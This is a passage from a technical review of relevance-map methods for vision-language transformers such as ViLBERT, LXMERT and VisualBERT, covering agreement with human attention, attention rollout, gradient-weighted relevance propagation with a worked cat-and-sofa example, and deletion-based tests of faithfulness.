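| fixed map favouring the centre | 0.458 | |
| saliency without a question | 0.497 | -0.063 |
| another person's map | 0.618 to 0.623 | |

Sikarwar and Kreiman compared ViLBERT only with the random map, the older models and people. In that comparison, ViLBERT's 0.434 closes much of the gap between the older models and the human ceiling. They observe that the more accurate models agree better with people. SAN-2 answered 58.9 per cent of the standard test questions correctly, HieCoAtt 62.1 and ViLBERT 70.92. Sikarwar and Kreiman suggest that models that capture human attention better might also answer better. Others pursued this idea by training models to match human maps, which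 a later section discusses.

The two baselines they left out weaken the case for co-attention considerably. Neither the central map nor the saliency map uses the question, yet both score higher than ViLBERT. People tend to photograph and ask about things in the middle of a picture, so a map can score well without using the question. Das and colleagues controlled for this by dropping the central human maps. The saliency map's correlation then fell below zero, and HieCoAtt's, at 0.114, became the highest of those tested. ViLBERT might do well on this reduced set too, but Sikarwar and Kreiman don't report a figure for it.

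They attribute ViLBERT's lead over the older models to better co-attention. But ViLBERT's maps agreed with people's more when it was given a random question than the older models' maps did when they were given the right question. Co-attention guided by the question can't explain the part of the lead that remains with a random question. A more likely reason is the object detector, which places its boxes around the sort of things people ask about, whereas the older models spread their attention over a grid.

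Newer experiments also make it doubtful that transformers generally attend more like people than other models do. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioning models on the same data and compared their attention with the eye movements of 49 people. The models that wrote captions with an LSTM reached 81 to 89 per cent of the agreement between two people, while those that used a transformer reached 47 to 74 per cent, even with their best-matching head. However, the LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of 196 patches, where people concentrated on roughly 18 to 26, and rank correlation doesn't penalise this difference. Captioning is also a different task from answering questions, and the LSTM and transformer caption writers differed in size, so the result doesn't overturn the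 2022 comparison. But it does suggest that architecture alone cannot account for ViLBERT's lead.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a control for the task. When Gemma, a generative model from Google, searched for an object that was in the picture, its maps had a mean correlation of 0.70 with the fixations of people searching for the same object, but only 0.16 with those of people viewing the picture freely. This agreement clearly depended on the task, unlike much of ViLBERT's, but it may only mean that both the model and the people found the object.

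### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

Even a perfect correlation with human attention would not prove that ViLBERT used the regions its maps highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject using human reference labels to judge faithfulness, because such labels reflect what a model ought to do, but an explanation must also account for the model's wrong answers.

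This objection applies to VQA-HAT, where workers knew the correct answer and sharpened the parts of the image that supported it. Agreement with the resulting human map therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Suppose a model calls a black cat white because it used the colour of the sofa. A faithful map would highlight the sofa and score badly, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the cat would score well. The human map is also the same for every model, so it cannot show whether two models used different parts of the picture to reach the same answer.

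Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, considering human attention "not very relevant for analyzing models". They studied generative models by searching for the image regions that lower the answer's probability most when removed and raise it most when restored. On VQA-HAT, their maps had a rank correlation of about -0.20 with human attention maps.

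Shen (2025) disputes that result in *GLIMPSE*, which presents a method of the same name for explaining a whole written answer. For each word of the answer, GLIMPSE multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and keeps the positive products, much as Eggen and colleagues did for text. It combines these products across heads and layers, giving later layers more influence. It then averages the maps of all the words, giving more weight to words that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question. With Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model with 32 billion parameters, GLIMPSE's maps had a correlation of 0.250 with human maps, compared with 0.015 for plain attention weights. Shen argues that the earlier mismatch with people came from the search method, which rewards small scattered spots, rather than from the models themselves. He concedes that he used a different model and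 possibly different questions.

When Shen removed the extra influence of later layers from GLIMPSE, the correlation for the same model fell from 0.250 to -0.167. A low score may therefore mean that the model used different regions than people would, or that the explanation method failed to find the regions it used. Shen also compared different settings for GLIMPSE and reported the one that agreed best with people, so some of the 0.250 may come from tuning the method to look plausible.

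His best defence of human maps as a benchmark comes from a deletion test rather than from agreement. He ran the test, which a later section examines in detail, on the human maps and on those of each explanation method. Over the first 30 per cent of patches deleted, the model's remaining confidence averaged 0.589 for the human maps, 0.617 for GLIMPSE and at least 0.719 for the other methods, where lower is better. The human maps also did best when he restored patches to a blurred image. On average, then, the model did depend on the regions that people had sharpened, so an explanation that consistently points elsewhere is suspect.

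However, an average is a poor guide to a single answer. When the model was asked what type of tennis court a picture shows, it correctly answered clay. The people had sharpened the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. Its map therefore differed from the people's choice, but it showed better evidence for the answer.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, use human annotations without assuming that the model follows them. They run a model on all the objects in a picture, then on only those that annotators consider relevant to the question, and then on only the others. An answer passes if it stays the same in the second run and changes in the third. In UpDn, an attention-based model that predates vision-language transformers, the objects with the most attention matched the relevant ones 60.9 per cent of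 the time for answers that passed and 26.6 per cent for those that failed. In that model, at least, human-like attention was some evidence that the answer depended on the right objects, but it was not reliable.

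## Tracing relevance through LXMERT and VisualBERT

The maps made from ViLBERT's co-attention left out everything the network did with the attended vectors afterwards, and they looked the same whichever answer one wanted to explain. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) addressed both problems. Its method, which grew out of several simpler ones, calculates how much each word and each region contributed to the score of one answer, such as "black", through all the attention layers. As far as Chefer, Gur and Wolf knew, it was the first such method to cover co-attention as well as self-attention, in which tokens draw on others in their own sequence.

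### Last-layer attention and rollout

The simplest relevance map for a transformer is the last layer's attention table, averaged over the heads. The CLS row of that table gives one number per token. But the earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how misleading attention weights can be. They trained a small six-layer transformer to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the right answer depends on "key". To measure each word's importance, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The last layer's attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these scores.

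Their alternative, attention rollout, combines the tables of all layers. It first corrects each table for the residual connection, which adds a token's previous vector to whatever attention delivers. If $W_l$ is the attention table of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the corrected table is

$$A_l=\tfrac{1}{2}W_l+\tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Rollout then multiplies the corrected tables, $A_L\cdots A_2A_1$. Suppose 0.4 of the mixture for CLS in the second layer comes from "cat", and 0.5 of the mixture for "cat" in the first layer comes from the cat's box. This path contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the link between CLS and the box, and the matrix product adds up all such paths.

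On the verb task, rollout's correlation with the replacement scores was 0.71. The improvement did not extend to every model. For a BERT model trained to classify film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for the last layer and 0.13 for rollout. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between two tokens. It did about as well as rollout on the verb task, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

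Rollout gives every head the same influence and produces the same map for every answer. It also cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. For example, in one sentence about an "article" on large "systems", the model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout gave high weights to both nouns, although the plural "systems" favoured the wrong answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout accumulates such opposing contributions when they should cancel out. In their examples from film reviews, rollout mostly highlighted a separator token that carries no content.

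### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Grad-CAM's relevance map depends on the answer being explained. Its inventors made it for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of feature maps. Grad-CAM weights each map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the chosen answer's score, then adds the maps up. To adapt it to transformers, Chefer and colleagues treated each attention head in the last layer as one feature map, using the CLS row of its attention table. They could not use the layer's output vectors because only the CLS vector feeds the classifier, so the gradients of all the others are zero. This version ignores the earlier layers, and on film reviews it often highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict.

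The main proposal of the 2020 paper started from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP distributes the answer's score backwards through the network. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In its basic form, the rule is

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_j^+w_{ji}^+}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}^+w_{j'i}^+}\,R_i$$

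where $x_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $i$, $R_i$ is the relevance of that unit, and the plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

This scheme runs into trouble at two points in a transformer. The first is the residual connection. If the old vector contributes 100 to some entry and attention contributes −99, the sum is 1, and a proportional split assigns them relevances of 100 and −99. The total is still 1, but the individual relevances are much larger in magnitude. The second is the product of attention weights and value vectors. The network computes both factors from the input, so both must receive relevance, but a proportional split gives the full amount to each and doubles the total.

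Chefer and colleagues solved both problems by rescaling the two sides so that their relevances add up to the original amount. For the attention product, they gave half the relevance to the weights and half to the values. In each layer, they then multiplied the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, set negative products to zero, averaged over the heads and added the identity matrix. Finally, they multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

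The resulting maps differed from answer to answer and drew on the whole network. However, the method covered only self-attention, so it could handle VisualBERT but had no rule for LXMERT's co-attention layers. It also required a custom implementation of every layer, since each type needs its own LRP rule.

### Weighting the heads by gradients

The 2021 method dispenses with LRP and uses the attention weights themselves. One runs the model on an image and a question, chooses an answer and computes the gradient of its score $y$ with respect to every attention weight in every layer. For each layer, this gives a weighted attention table

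$$\bar{A}=\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big]$$

Here $A$ holds the attention weights and $\nabla A$ holds their gradients. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, the plus sign replaces negative products with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads.

Suppose the attention weight from "cat" to the cat's box is 0.6 in one head and 0.4 in another, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. The products are 0.30 and −0.20. The method sets the negative product to zero, so the entry in $\bar{A}$ is the average of 0.30 and 0, which is 0.15. Chefer and colleagues weight the heads because Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that some heads matter much more than others, which makes a simple average misleading.

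The product of weight and gradient has a clear meaning within one layer. A head's output at position $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $o_i$, then

$$A_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}=g_i\cdot(A_{ij}v_j)$$

The right-hand side estimates how much the answer's score would fall if the head left out what position $i$ takes from token $j$. The estimate is linear, so it is reliable only for small changes, but it takes the value vector into account. A head that gives 90 per cent of its attention to the sofa therefore receives almost no relevance if the sofa's value vector hardly affects the score of "black".

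### Four relevance matrices

For a two-stream model such as LXMERT, the method keeps four matrices. $R^{tt}$ records how much each text position has taken from each word, and $R^{ti}$ how much it has taken from each region. $R^{ii}$ and $R^{it}$ do the same for the image positions, with regions and words respectively. Before any attention, each position contains only its own token, so

$$R^{tt}=I,\quad R^{ii}=I,\quad R^{ti}=0,\quad R^{it}=0$$

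Although the gradients come from a backward pass, the method updates these matrices from the first layer to the last. When the text passes through a self-attention layer with weighted table $\bar{A}^{tt}$, the updates are

$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar{A}^{tt}R^{tt}$$

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar{A}^{tt}R^{ti}$$

If CLS draws on the position of "cat", it takes on a share of everything that position already contains, from both words and regions. The update adds to the old matrix to reflect the residual connection. $R^{ti}$ stays zero throughout LXMERT's nine text-only layers.

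Co-attention requires a preparatory step. Chefer and colleagues split $R^{tt}$ into the identity matrix it started from and a remainder $\hat{R}^{tt}=R^{tt}-I$, which holds what each position has taken from its context. Multiplying by gradients usually makes this remainder small. They wanted a token's own content and its context to count equally, so they divided every row of the remainder by its sum before adding the identity matrix back:

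$$\bar{R}^{tt}_{mn}=\frac{\hat{R}^{tt}_{mn}}{\sum_l\hat{R}^{tt}_{ml}}+I_{mn}$$

They normalised $R^{ii}$ in the same way. When the text then draws on the image with weighted table $\bar{A}^{ti}$, the updates are

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}^{ti}\,\bar{R}^{ii}$$

$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar{A}^{ti}R^{it}$$

The factor $\bar{R}^{ii}$ accounts for the information that the regions have already exchanged among themselves. If the sofa's vector contains information about the cat, a word that draws on the sofa also receives some of that information. The factor $(\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}$ is meant to do the same for the text, but the transpose has an odd effect, shown in the example below.

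The update of $R^{tt}$ covers information that passes from the text to the image and back. In LXMERT's first joint layer, the cat's box may take information from the word "colour". If the word "cat" then takes information from that box in the second joint layer, it also receives some of the information from "colour".

The image side uses the same rules with $t$ and $i$ exchanged. After the last layer, the CLS row of $R^{tt}$ gives each word's relevance, and the CLS row of $R^{ti}$ gives each region's relevance.

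VisualBERT is a single-stream model, so it needs only one relevance matrix $R$, which covers all words and regions, including the links between them. The method starts with the identity matrix and applies the update $R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$ once in each of the 12 layers. The result equals the product $(I+\bar{A}_{12})\cdots(I+\bar{A}_1)$, so the method amounts to rollout with gradient-weighted attention tables.

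| Step | VisualBERT | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| weight the heads by gradients | yes | yes |
| self-attention: update relevance within the sequence | yes, one matrix for all tokens | yes, for text and image separately |
| self-attention: pass on relevance from the other modality | no | yes |
| normalise the rows | no | yes |
| co-attention: add relevance from the other modality | no | yes |
| co-attention: add relevance that returns by way of the other modality | no | yes |

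The row to read is always the one for the token that supplies the output, so for the 2019 VisualBERT it is the mask token's row rather than the CLS row. Chefer and colleagues say their rules also cover ViLBERT. But ViLBERT multiplies its CLS vector by a vector for the whole image, so the CLS row alone would account for only one of the two factors.

They also applied the method to DETR, an object detector in which a decoder attends to an encoded image. The image never attends to the decoder, so no relevance can return that way and the last rule in the table does not apply.

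### A cat, a sofa and two words

A small example shows the rules at work. The text consists of CLS and "cat", in that order, and the image has two regions, a cat and a sofa. Each stream first has one layer of self-attention, with the weighted tables

$$\bar{A}^{tt}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar{A}^{ii}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

CLS therefore draws on "cat" with a weight of 0.3, and the sofa region draws on the cat region with a weight of 0.1. Starting from identity matrices, the self-attention updates give

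$$R^{tt}=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.3\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^{ii}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\0.1&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the normalisation, we subtract the identity matrix, which leaves the original tables. In the text table, the rows add up to 0.4 and 0.2, and in the image table both add up to 0.2. Dividing by these sums and adding the identity matrix back gives

$$\bar{R}^{tt}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.75\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar{R}^{ii}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

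Next comes co-attention, in which the text draws on the image. The word "cat" looks only at the cat region, while CLS divides its attention evenly:

$$\bar{A}^{ti}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Since $R^{ti}$ is still zero, its new value is the product of the three matrices:

$$R^{ti}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0\\0.75&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3125&0.1875\\1.7875&0.1125\end{pmatrix}$$

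For CLS, the relevance of the cat region is now 0.3125 and that of the sofa region is 0.1875. The cat region's relevance is higher only because the sofa's vector contains some of the cat's. $R^{tt}$ doesn't change in this step if both directions of co-attention use the matrices from before the layer, since $R^{it}$ was zero then.

Finally, the text goes through a second self-attention layer with the same weights as the first. CLS keeps its row, adds 0.1 times that row, and adds 0.3 times the row of "cat":

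$$1.1\times(0.3125,\ 0.1875)+0.3\times(1.7875,\ 0.1125)=(0.88,\ 0.24)$$

The cat region's share of the relevance has risen from 63 to 79 per cent because CLS now draws on "cat", which had attended to the cat region in the previous layer. The CLS row of the co-attention table gave both regions 0.1, so someone reading only that row would have concluded that the cat and the sofa mattered equally.

### The transpose

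After co-attention, "cat" has a relevance of 0.1125 for the sofa in the example, which looks wrong because its attention to the sofa was zero. The value comes from CLS. Because CLS had earlier attended to "cat", the transposed matrix adds 0.75 times the co-attention row of CLS to the row of "cat".

This makes sense if the rows of $R^{ti}$ stand for the original words and the matrix records which word interacted with which region. But under the self-attention rules, the same rows stand for positions in the network, each of which takes in content from other positions. These two interpretations are inconsistent, and Chefer and colleagues do not explain why they transposed the matrix. A misprint is unlikely, since the transpose also appears in their formula for extending rollout to co-attention.

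Removing the transpose would not solve the problem. CLS would then receive a share of what "cat" takes from the image in this layer, before any self-attention has passed it on. In the network, the image information that CLS receives from co-attention depends only on its own attention weights, which suggests leaving out the left factor altogether. The three versions give these results for CLS:

| Left factor | After co-attention (cat, sofa) | After the second self-attention (cat, sofa) | Cat region's share at the end |
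|---|---|---|---|
| transposed, as published | 0.3125, 0.1875 | 0.88, 0.24 | 79% |
| not transposed | 0.9125, 0.1875 | 1.484, 0.206 | 88% |
| none | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.515, 0.165 | 76% |

The cat region ranks first in every version, but the order could easily differ with 36 regions and closer scores. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2023) later separated the two readings. Their co-attention rule for relevance has no left factor, and they compute the interactions between original words and regions in a separate matrix, with a transposed factor on the left.

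### Derived steps and heuristic ones

Some of the rules follow from how a transformer works, or at least a simplified one. The starting values are exact, since no token has received information from any other before the first attention layer. Adding and multiplying the tables would also be exact if each layer only added a weighted mixture of the tokens to its input. Abnar and Zuidema derive rollout from this simplified network and therefore advise caution. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the token vectors change.

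Real layers also transform the value vectors, rescale each token's vector in a step called LayerNorm, and pass it through a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network handles each token separately, so it moves nothing between positions, but it can amplify or erase part of a vector. *Token Transformation Matters* criticises earlier methods for considering only attention weights and neglecting these transformations. The criticism applies to the way the 2021 method combines layers, but it is not entirely fair, because the method's gradients depend on the value vectors and on all later layers.

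In the example, CLS attends to the position of "cat" with a weight of 0.3 in the second self-attention layer. By then, the vector at that position contains the word and much of the cat region. Perhaps only the part from the region affected the answer. The rules can't separate the two contributions, so they add 0.36 to the relevance of the word and 0.54 to that of the region.

Multiplying gradient-weighted tables also has no basis in the chain rule, the calculus rule for combining the effects of successive steps. Each gradient already measures an effect on the final score, so a path through two attention layers includes that effect twice. If we double all the answer scores, the model still chooses the same answer, but every gradient doubles. Under the self-attention rules, a path through one layer then counts twice as much as before, and a path through two layers counts four times as much.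 In the example, the cat region's share would rise from 79 to 83 per cent for the same image and answer.

The method drops negative products partly because of this multiplication. If two successive steps both lowered the score of "black", their product would be positive and would look like support for "black". Setting negative values to zero prevents that, but it also makes a region that lowered the answer's score look the same as one that had no effect. And because the method drops negative products before averaging over the heads, opposing heads no longer cancel. In the earlier example with products of 0.30 and −0.20, a plain average would be 0.05, but the method gives 0.15. If the second product had been −0.30, the plain average would be zero, but the method would still give 0.15. Chefer and colleagues had criticised rollout for much the same problem.

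The normalisation is also a choice. CLS had taken 0.4 from its context and "cat" had taken 0.2, but after normalisation both count as 1. Huang and colleagues object to weighting a token's old content and its new context equally, and instead calculate the proportions from gradients.

Normalisation also changes the size of region scores relative to word scores. At the end of the example, the relevance for CLS is 0.69 for the word "cat" and 0.88 for the cat region. Without the normalisation and the left factor, the word would still score 0.69, but the region would score only 0.29. We can therefore use the scores to rank regions against regions and words against words, but not to judge whether the image or the question mattered more.

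A more principled method would require the relevance scores to add up to the answer's score, a property known as conservation. The 2021 rules don't have it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, with Wolf among them, built a method around it. They started from a simple technique that multiplies each input by its gradient, and proved that it breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. In LayerNorm, almost all the relevance disappears. If $\epsilon$ is the small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, the total relevance before the step is

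$$\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)$$

times the total after it. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, only about a thousandth is left. In attention heads, the total changes because the tokens influence the output twice, once through their vectors and once through the attention weights computed from them.

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants when they compute the explanation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) traces this treatment of attention weights to a rule for older recurrent networks. With constant attention weights, however, a token receives no relevance for the query it supplied. If the word "cat" in a question about an image matters because it directs attention to the cat's box, this method gives all the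 relevance from that step to the box.

Later work has tried to justify other parts of the calculation more rigorously. In *Beyond Intuition*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that ambiguous formulations in earlier methods cause errors to accumulate, and derive their own from the gradient with respect to each token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) replaces the gradients with attention-head weights learned from how the model's output changes when parts of the input are removed.

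In 2020, Chefer and colleagues noted that researchers disagree about what a relevance map should show, and wrote that they aimed to do better on the field's accepted benchmarks. They never claimed to have derived every step of their method. A year later, they dropped LRP because the maps did about as well without it in deletion tests, and the method then needed only a few additions to the attention layers' code instead of a new implementation of the whole network.

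## Testing relevance maps by deleting regions and words

Some rules of the 2021 method are heuristic, so its justification had to come from experiments, mainly deletion tests. It beat its predecessors in most of these tests, though often by small margins. Later researchers changed both the method and the test, partly because a good average score doesn't guarantee that any single map is right.

### Removing tokens in both orders

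Chefer and colleagues picked 10,000 random samples from the VQA validation set and computed a relevance map for each. They then gradually removed the tokens of one modality, left the other intact, and measured the model's accuracy at each step.

The researchers removed tokens in two orders. If the map is good, removing the most relevant tokens first should make accuracy drop steeply, because the model immediately loses what it relied on. Removing the least relevant tokens first should leave accuracy steady until few tokens remain. For the question about the cat's colour, the first order should remove the cat at once, while the second should leave it until last, with the model still answering "black".

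The area under the accuracy curve is the average accuracy over the whole removal, which gives one number for each removal order. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly with all its boxes, 50 per cent without the more relevant half and 45 per cent without any. Straight lines between these points give an area of 53.75 for removing the most relevant boxes first. If the model scores 68 per cent without the less relevant half, the area for the opposite order is 62.75. The curves for all maps start and end at the same points, so they can differ only in between.

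These are the areas for LXMERT. The 2020 method is the same researchers' LRP-based method. Partial LRP uses LRP only to weight the last layer's heads.

| Map | Regions, least relevant first (higher is better) | Regions, most relevant first (lower is better) | Words, least relevant first (higher is better) | Words, most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |
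| 2021 method with LRP added | 62.41 | 51.10 | 48.25 | 21.68 |
| 2020 method | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| last-layer attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |

When the 2021 method's maps guided the deletions, LXMERT's accuracy held up well even after it had lost more than 80 per cent of its 36 regions, leaving about seven. Rollout's ranking of words was nearly reversed, since removing its lowest-ranked words first reduced accuracy more than removing its highest-ranked words first.

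Chefer and colleagues describe their advantage on images as sizeable. It was 1.78 points over the 2020 method in one order of removal and 1.65 in the other, compared with 0.46 and 0.07 for words. They also ran ablations, which removed parts of their own method. In one, each layer's relevance replaced the earlier relevance instead of adding to it, and the areas for regions were 60.41 and 60.40. A ranking that does equally well forwards and backwards is probably useless, so 60.4 can serve as a rough chance level. With the most relevant regions removed first, the 2020 method scored 7.65 points below that level and the 2021 method 9.30 points below. Grad-CAM stayed close to chance level in both orders.

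Chefer and colleagues reported their VisualBERT results only as curves. The 2021 method did about as well as the 2020 method overall and, by their account, clearly better on words. For the object detector DETR, they used the maps to outline the detected objects and reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the 2020 method.

### Why regions gained more than words

This pattern follows from the propagation rules. In LXMERT, a word's relevance builds up mainly through the self-attention rule, which both methods use, so for words they differ mainly in how they weight the attention heads. A region's relevance depends on co-attention, for which the 2020 method had no rule. Chefer and colleagues therefore applied that method using only the last co-attention table, which omits information that passed from regions to words in earlier joint layers. VisualBERT has no co-attention,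 so the two methods differ only in the head weights.

Adding LRP back separates the effect of the new rules from the effect of dropping LRP. When the most relevant regions were deleted first, the versions with and without LRP had the same area, so the full gain of 1.65 points came from the new rules. When the least relevant regions were deleted first, the new rules account for 0.95 of the 1.78 points gained, and dropping LRP accounts for the rest.

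The test was much less informative about the disputed details, and it can't settle whether the puzzling transposed factor belongs in the co-attention rule. Chefer and colleagues tried leaving out the normalisation and, separately, both of the rule's context factors, including the transposed one. With the least relevant regions removed first, the area fell from 63.24 to 62.49 without normalisation and 62.18 without the context factors. With the most relevant removed first, where a lower area is better, it improved slightly, from 51.10 to 50.60 and 50.57. They explain that LXMERT has only 36 regions, and that the top region was usually the same in every version and enough for the answer. With 10,000 questions, a single accuracy figure also has a sampling error of about half a point, though the error is smaller when two methods run on the same questions.

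### Accuracy that needs no image

Accuracy never reached zero, even when Chefer and colleagues removed every token of one modality, because the model could still guess from the other. This narrows the differences between maps' scores. On an image classifier, which has no question to guess from, the 2021 method's areas for the two removal orders were 54.61 and 17.32, a gap of 37 points. For LXMERT's regions, the gap was 12 points. The two models and their data differ in other ways, but part of the contrast must come from questions that LXMERT could answer without the image, where the ranking of regions can make little difference.

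Questions that the model answers incorrectly before any regions are removed also make the comparison less clear. Accuracy on these questions is already zero, so removing regions can't lower it, and the test hardly evaluates explanations of wrong answers.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, address both problems. They measure how likely the model finds its own original response, right or wrong, and rescale the curve between the full input and the empty one:

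$$r_k=\frac{f_k-f_K}{f_0-f_K}$$

Here $f_0$ is the likelihood with the full input, $f_k$ is the likelihood after $k$ steps of removal, and $f_K$ is the likelihood after everything has been removed. Every curve now runs from 1 to 0, so curves for different questions can be compared. But the rescaling also hides how much the image mattered. If removing the whole image lowers the likelihood from 0.90 to 0.89, the rescaled curve still falls from 1 to 0.

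*AnswerMap* (2026) introduces a new way of making relevance maps and tests it on Qwen3-VL, a generative model, using TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs. Deleting the whole image first showed which of the model's correct answers depended on it. Deleting only the region the map rated most relevant then changed 57.4 per cent of the answers that had needed the image and 22.0 per cent of those that hadn't.

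The 22.0 per cent is surprising, since the model could answer those questions without the image. Deleting a random region changed only 2.4 per cent of the answers, so simply damaging the picture can't be the main reason. Perhaps the model picked a wrong answer from what was left of the picture, whereas with no picture it would have guessed correctly. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the original answer came from the deleted region.

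### Damaged pictures and overlapping boxes

LXMERT always received 36 boxes in training, so seven boxes are an unusual input. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost important evidence, or it may handle incomplete pictures badly. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that in image classification, blacking out pixels pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and made one common type of explanation indistinguishable from random. With transformers, one can drop a region's tokens instead, which substantially reduced the distortion. Chefer and colleagues also removed tokens, but seven boxes are still an unusual input for LXMERT.

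Other researchers vary the kind of removal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, averaged over three kinds: cutting tokens out of the sequence, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with a mask or a vector of zeros. In *AnswerMap*'s tests on TextVQA, turning the deleted region grey and blurring it gave almost the same results. For the 2021 method's maps, 36.8 per cent of answers changed with grey and 36.5 per cent with blur.

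Overlapping boxes can instead make a deleted region look less important than it was, because another box may still contain the cat. Chefer and colleagues point out that LXMERT's boxes have been through non-maximum suppression, which discards a box if it overlaps too much with one that has a higher confidence score. But a small box inside a larger one can survive this step. If a box around the cat's head has a fifth of the area of the box around the whole cat, the two overlap by only 20 per cent on the usual measure.

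Information can also leak less visibly, because the detector processes the whole photograph before it describes each box. The numbers for a neighbouring box may therefore contain traces of the cat. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by blurring pixels and having the model re-encode the altered picture at every step. Even then, deleting one cat from a picture of two black cats may not change the answer.

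### Good averages and bad maps

Suppose deleting the region that the map ranks highest lowers the model's confidence in its answer by 0.30 for nine pictures and raises it by 0.20 for a tenth. The average drop is 0.25, which looks good even though the tenth map highlights a region that counted against the answer.

Liu and colleagues designed a test of whether a token's relevance score has the right sign. For each input, they remove the token with the largest score, positive or negative, and check whether the model's confidence changes in the expected direction. Removing a token with a positive score should lower confidence, so the map fails if confidence rises. In UpDn, the older attention-based model, they found that removing the 10% of regions with the most attention raised confidence on many questions.

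The test covered nine explanation methods, including the 2021 one, and several models, including LXMERT and VisualBERT. Most methods failed in a substantial share of cases, and four standard measures of faithfulness, including the area under the deletion curve, did not detect these failures. Raw attention did worst, and combining attention with gradients reduced the failures considerably. The 2021 method benefits from this combination, but it still can't mark a region as evidence against the answer.

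Yuan and colleagues' version of the deletion test can't reveal these failures either, because it forces each curve to fall or stay level, which removes any rise in the response's likelihood after a deletion.

A map can outperform those from other methods and still be far from the best possible. In Shen's deletion test, the regions that people had sharpened did better than those from any explanation method.

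### Weighting old and new relevance

The first of the later variants, by Huang and colleagues, kept the general design of the 2021 method but replaced its equal weighting of old and new relevance. For self-attention over all tokens, their update is

$$R\leftarrow\alpha R+\beta\bar{A}R,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

where the rows of $\bar{A}$ add up to one. To find $\alpha$, they multiply the token vectors before and after attention by their gradients and compare the positive parts. If attention accounts for a fifth of the total, $\beta$ is 0.2 and the old relevance keeps a weight of 0.8. They use a single $\alpha$ for the whole layer, however, so CLS and a full stop get the same split even if attention changed one of them far more than the other.

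Huang and colleagues tested this on CLIPmapper, which they built by adding a few trainable layers to CLIP's frozen encoders. Its single-stream and two-stream versions answered 65.1 and 65.9 per cent of the standard test questions correctly, compared with 72.5 for LXMERT. They repeated the deletion test on 10,000 held-out questions from VQA v2 and found an improvement over the 2021 method for words, but for regions they claim only to have beaten rollout. They also compared their weights with a fixed split of 0.5 each, but only on words, and they published curves without numerical values. There is therefore little evidence that the weighting makes better maps of the image.

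### Relevance in models that write their answers

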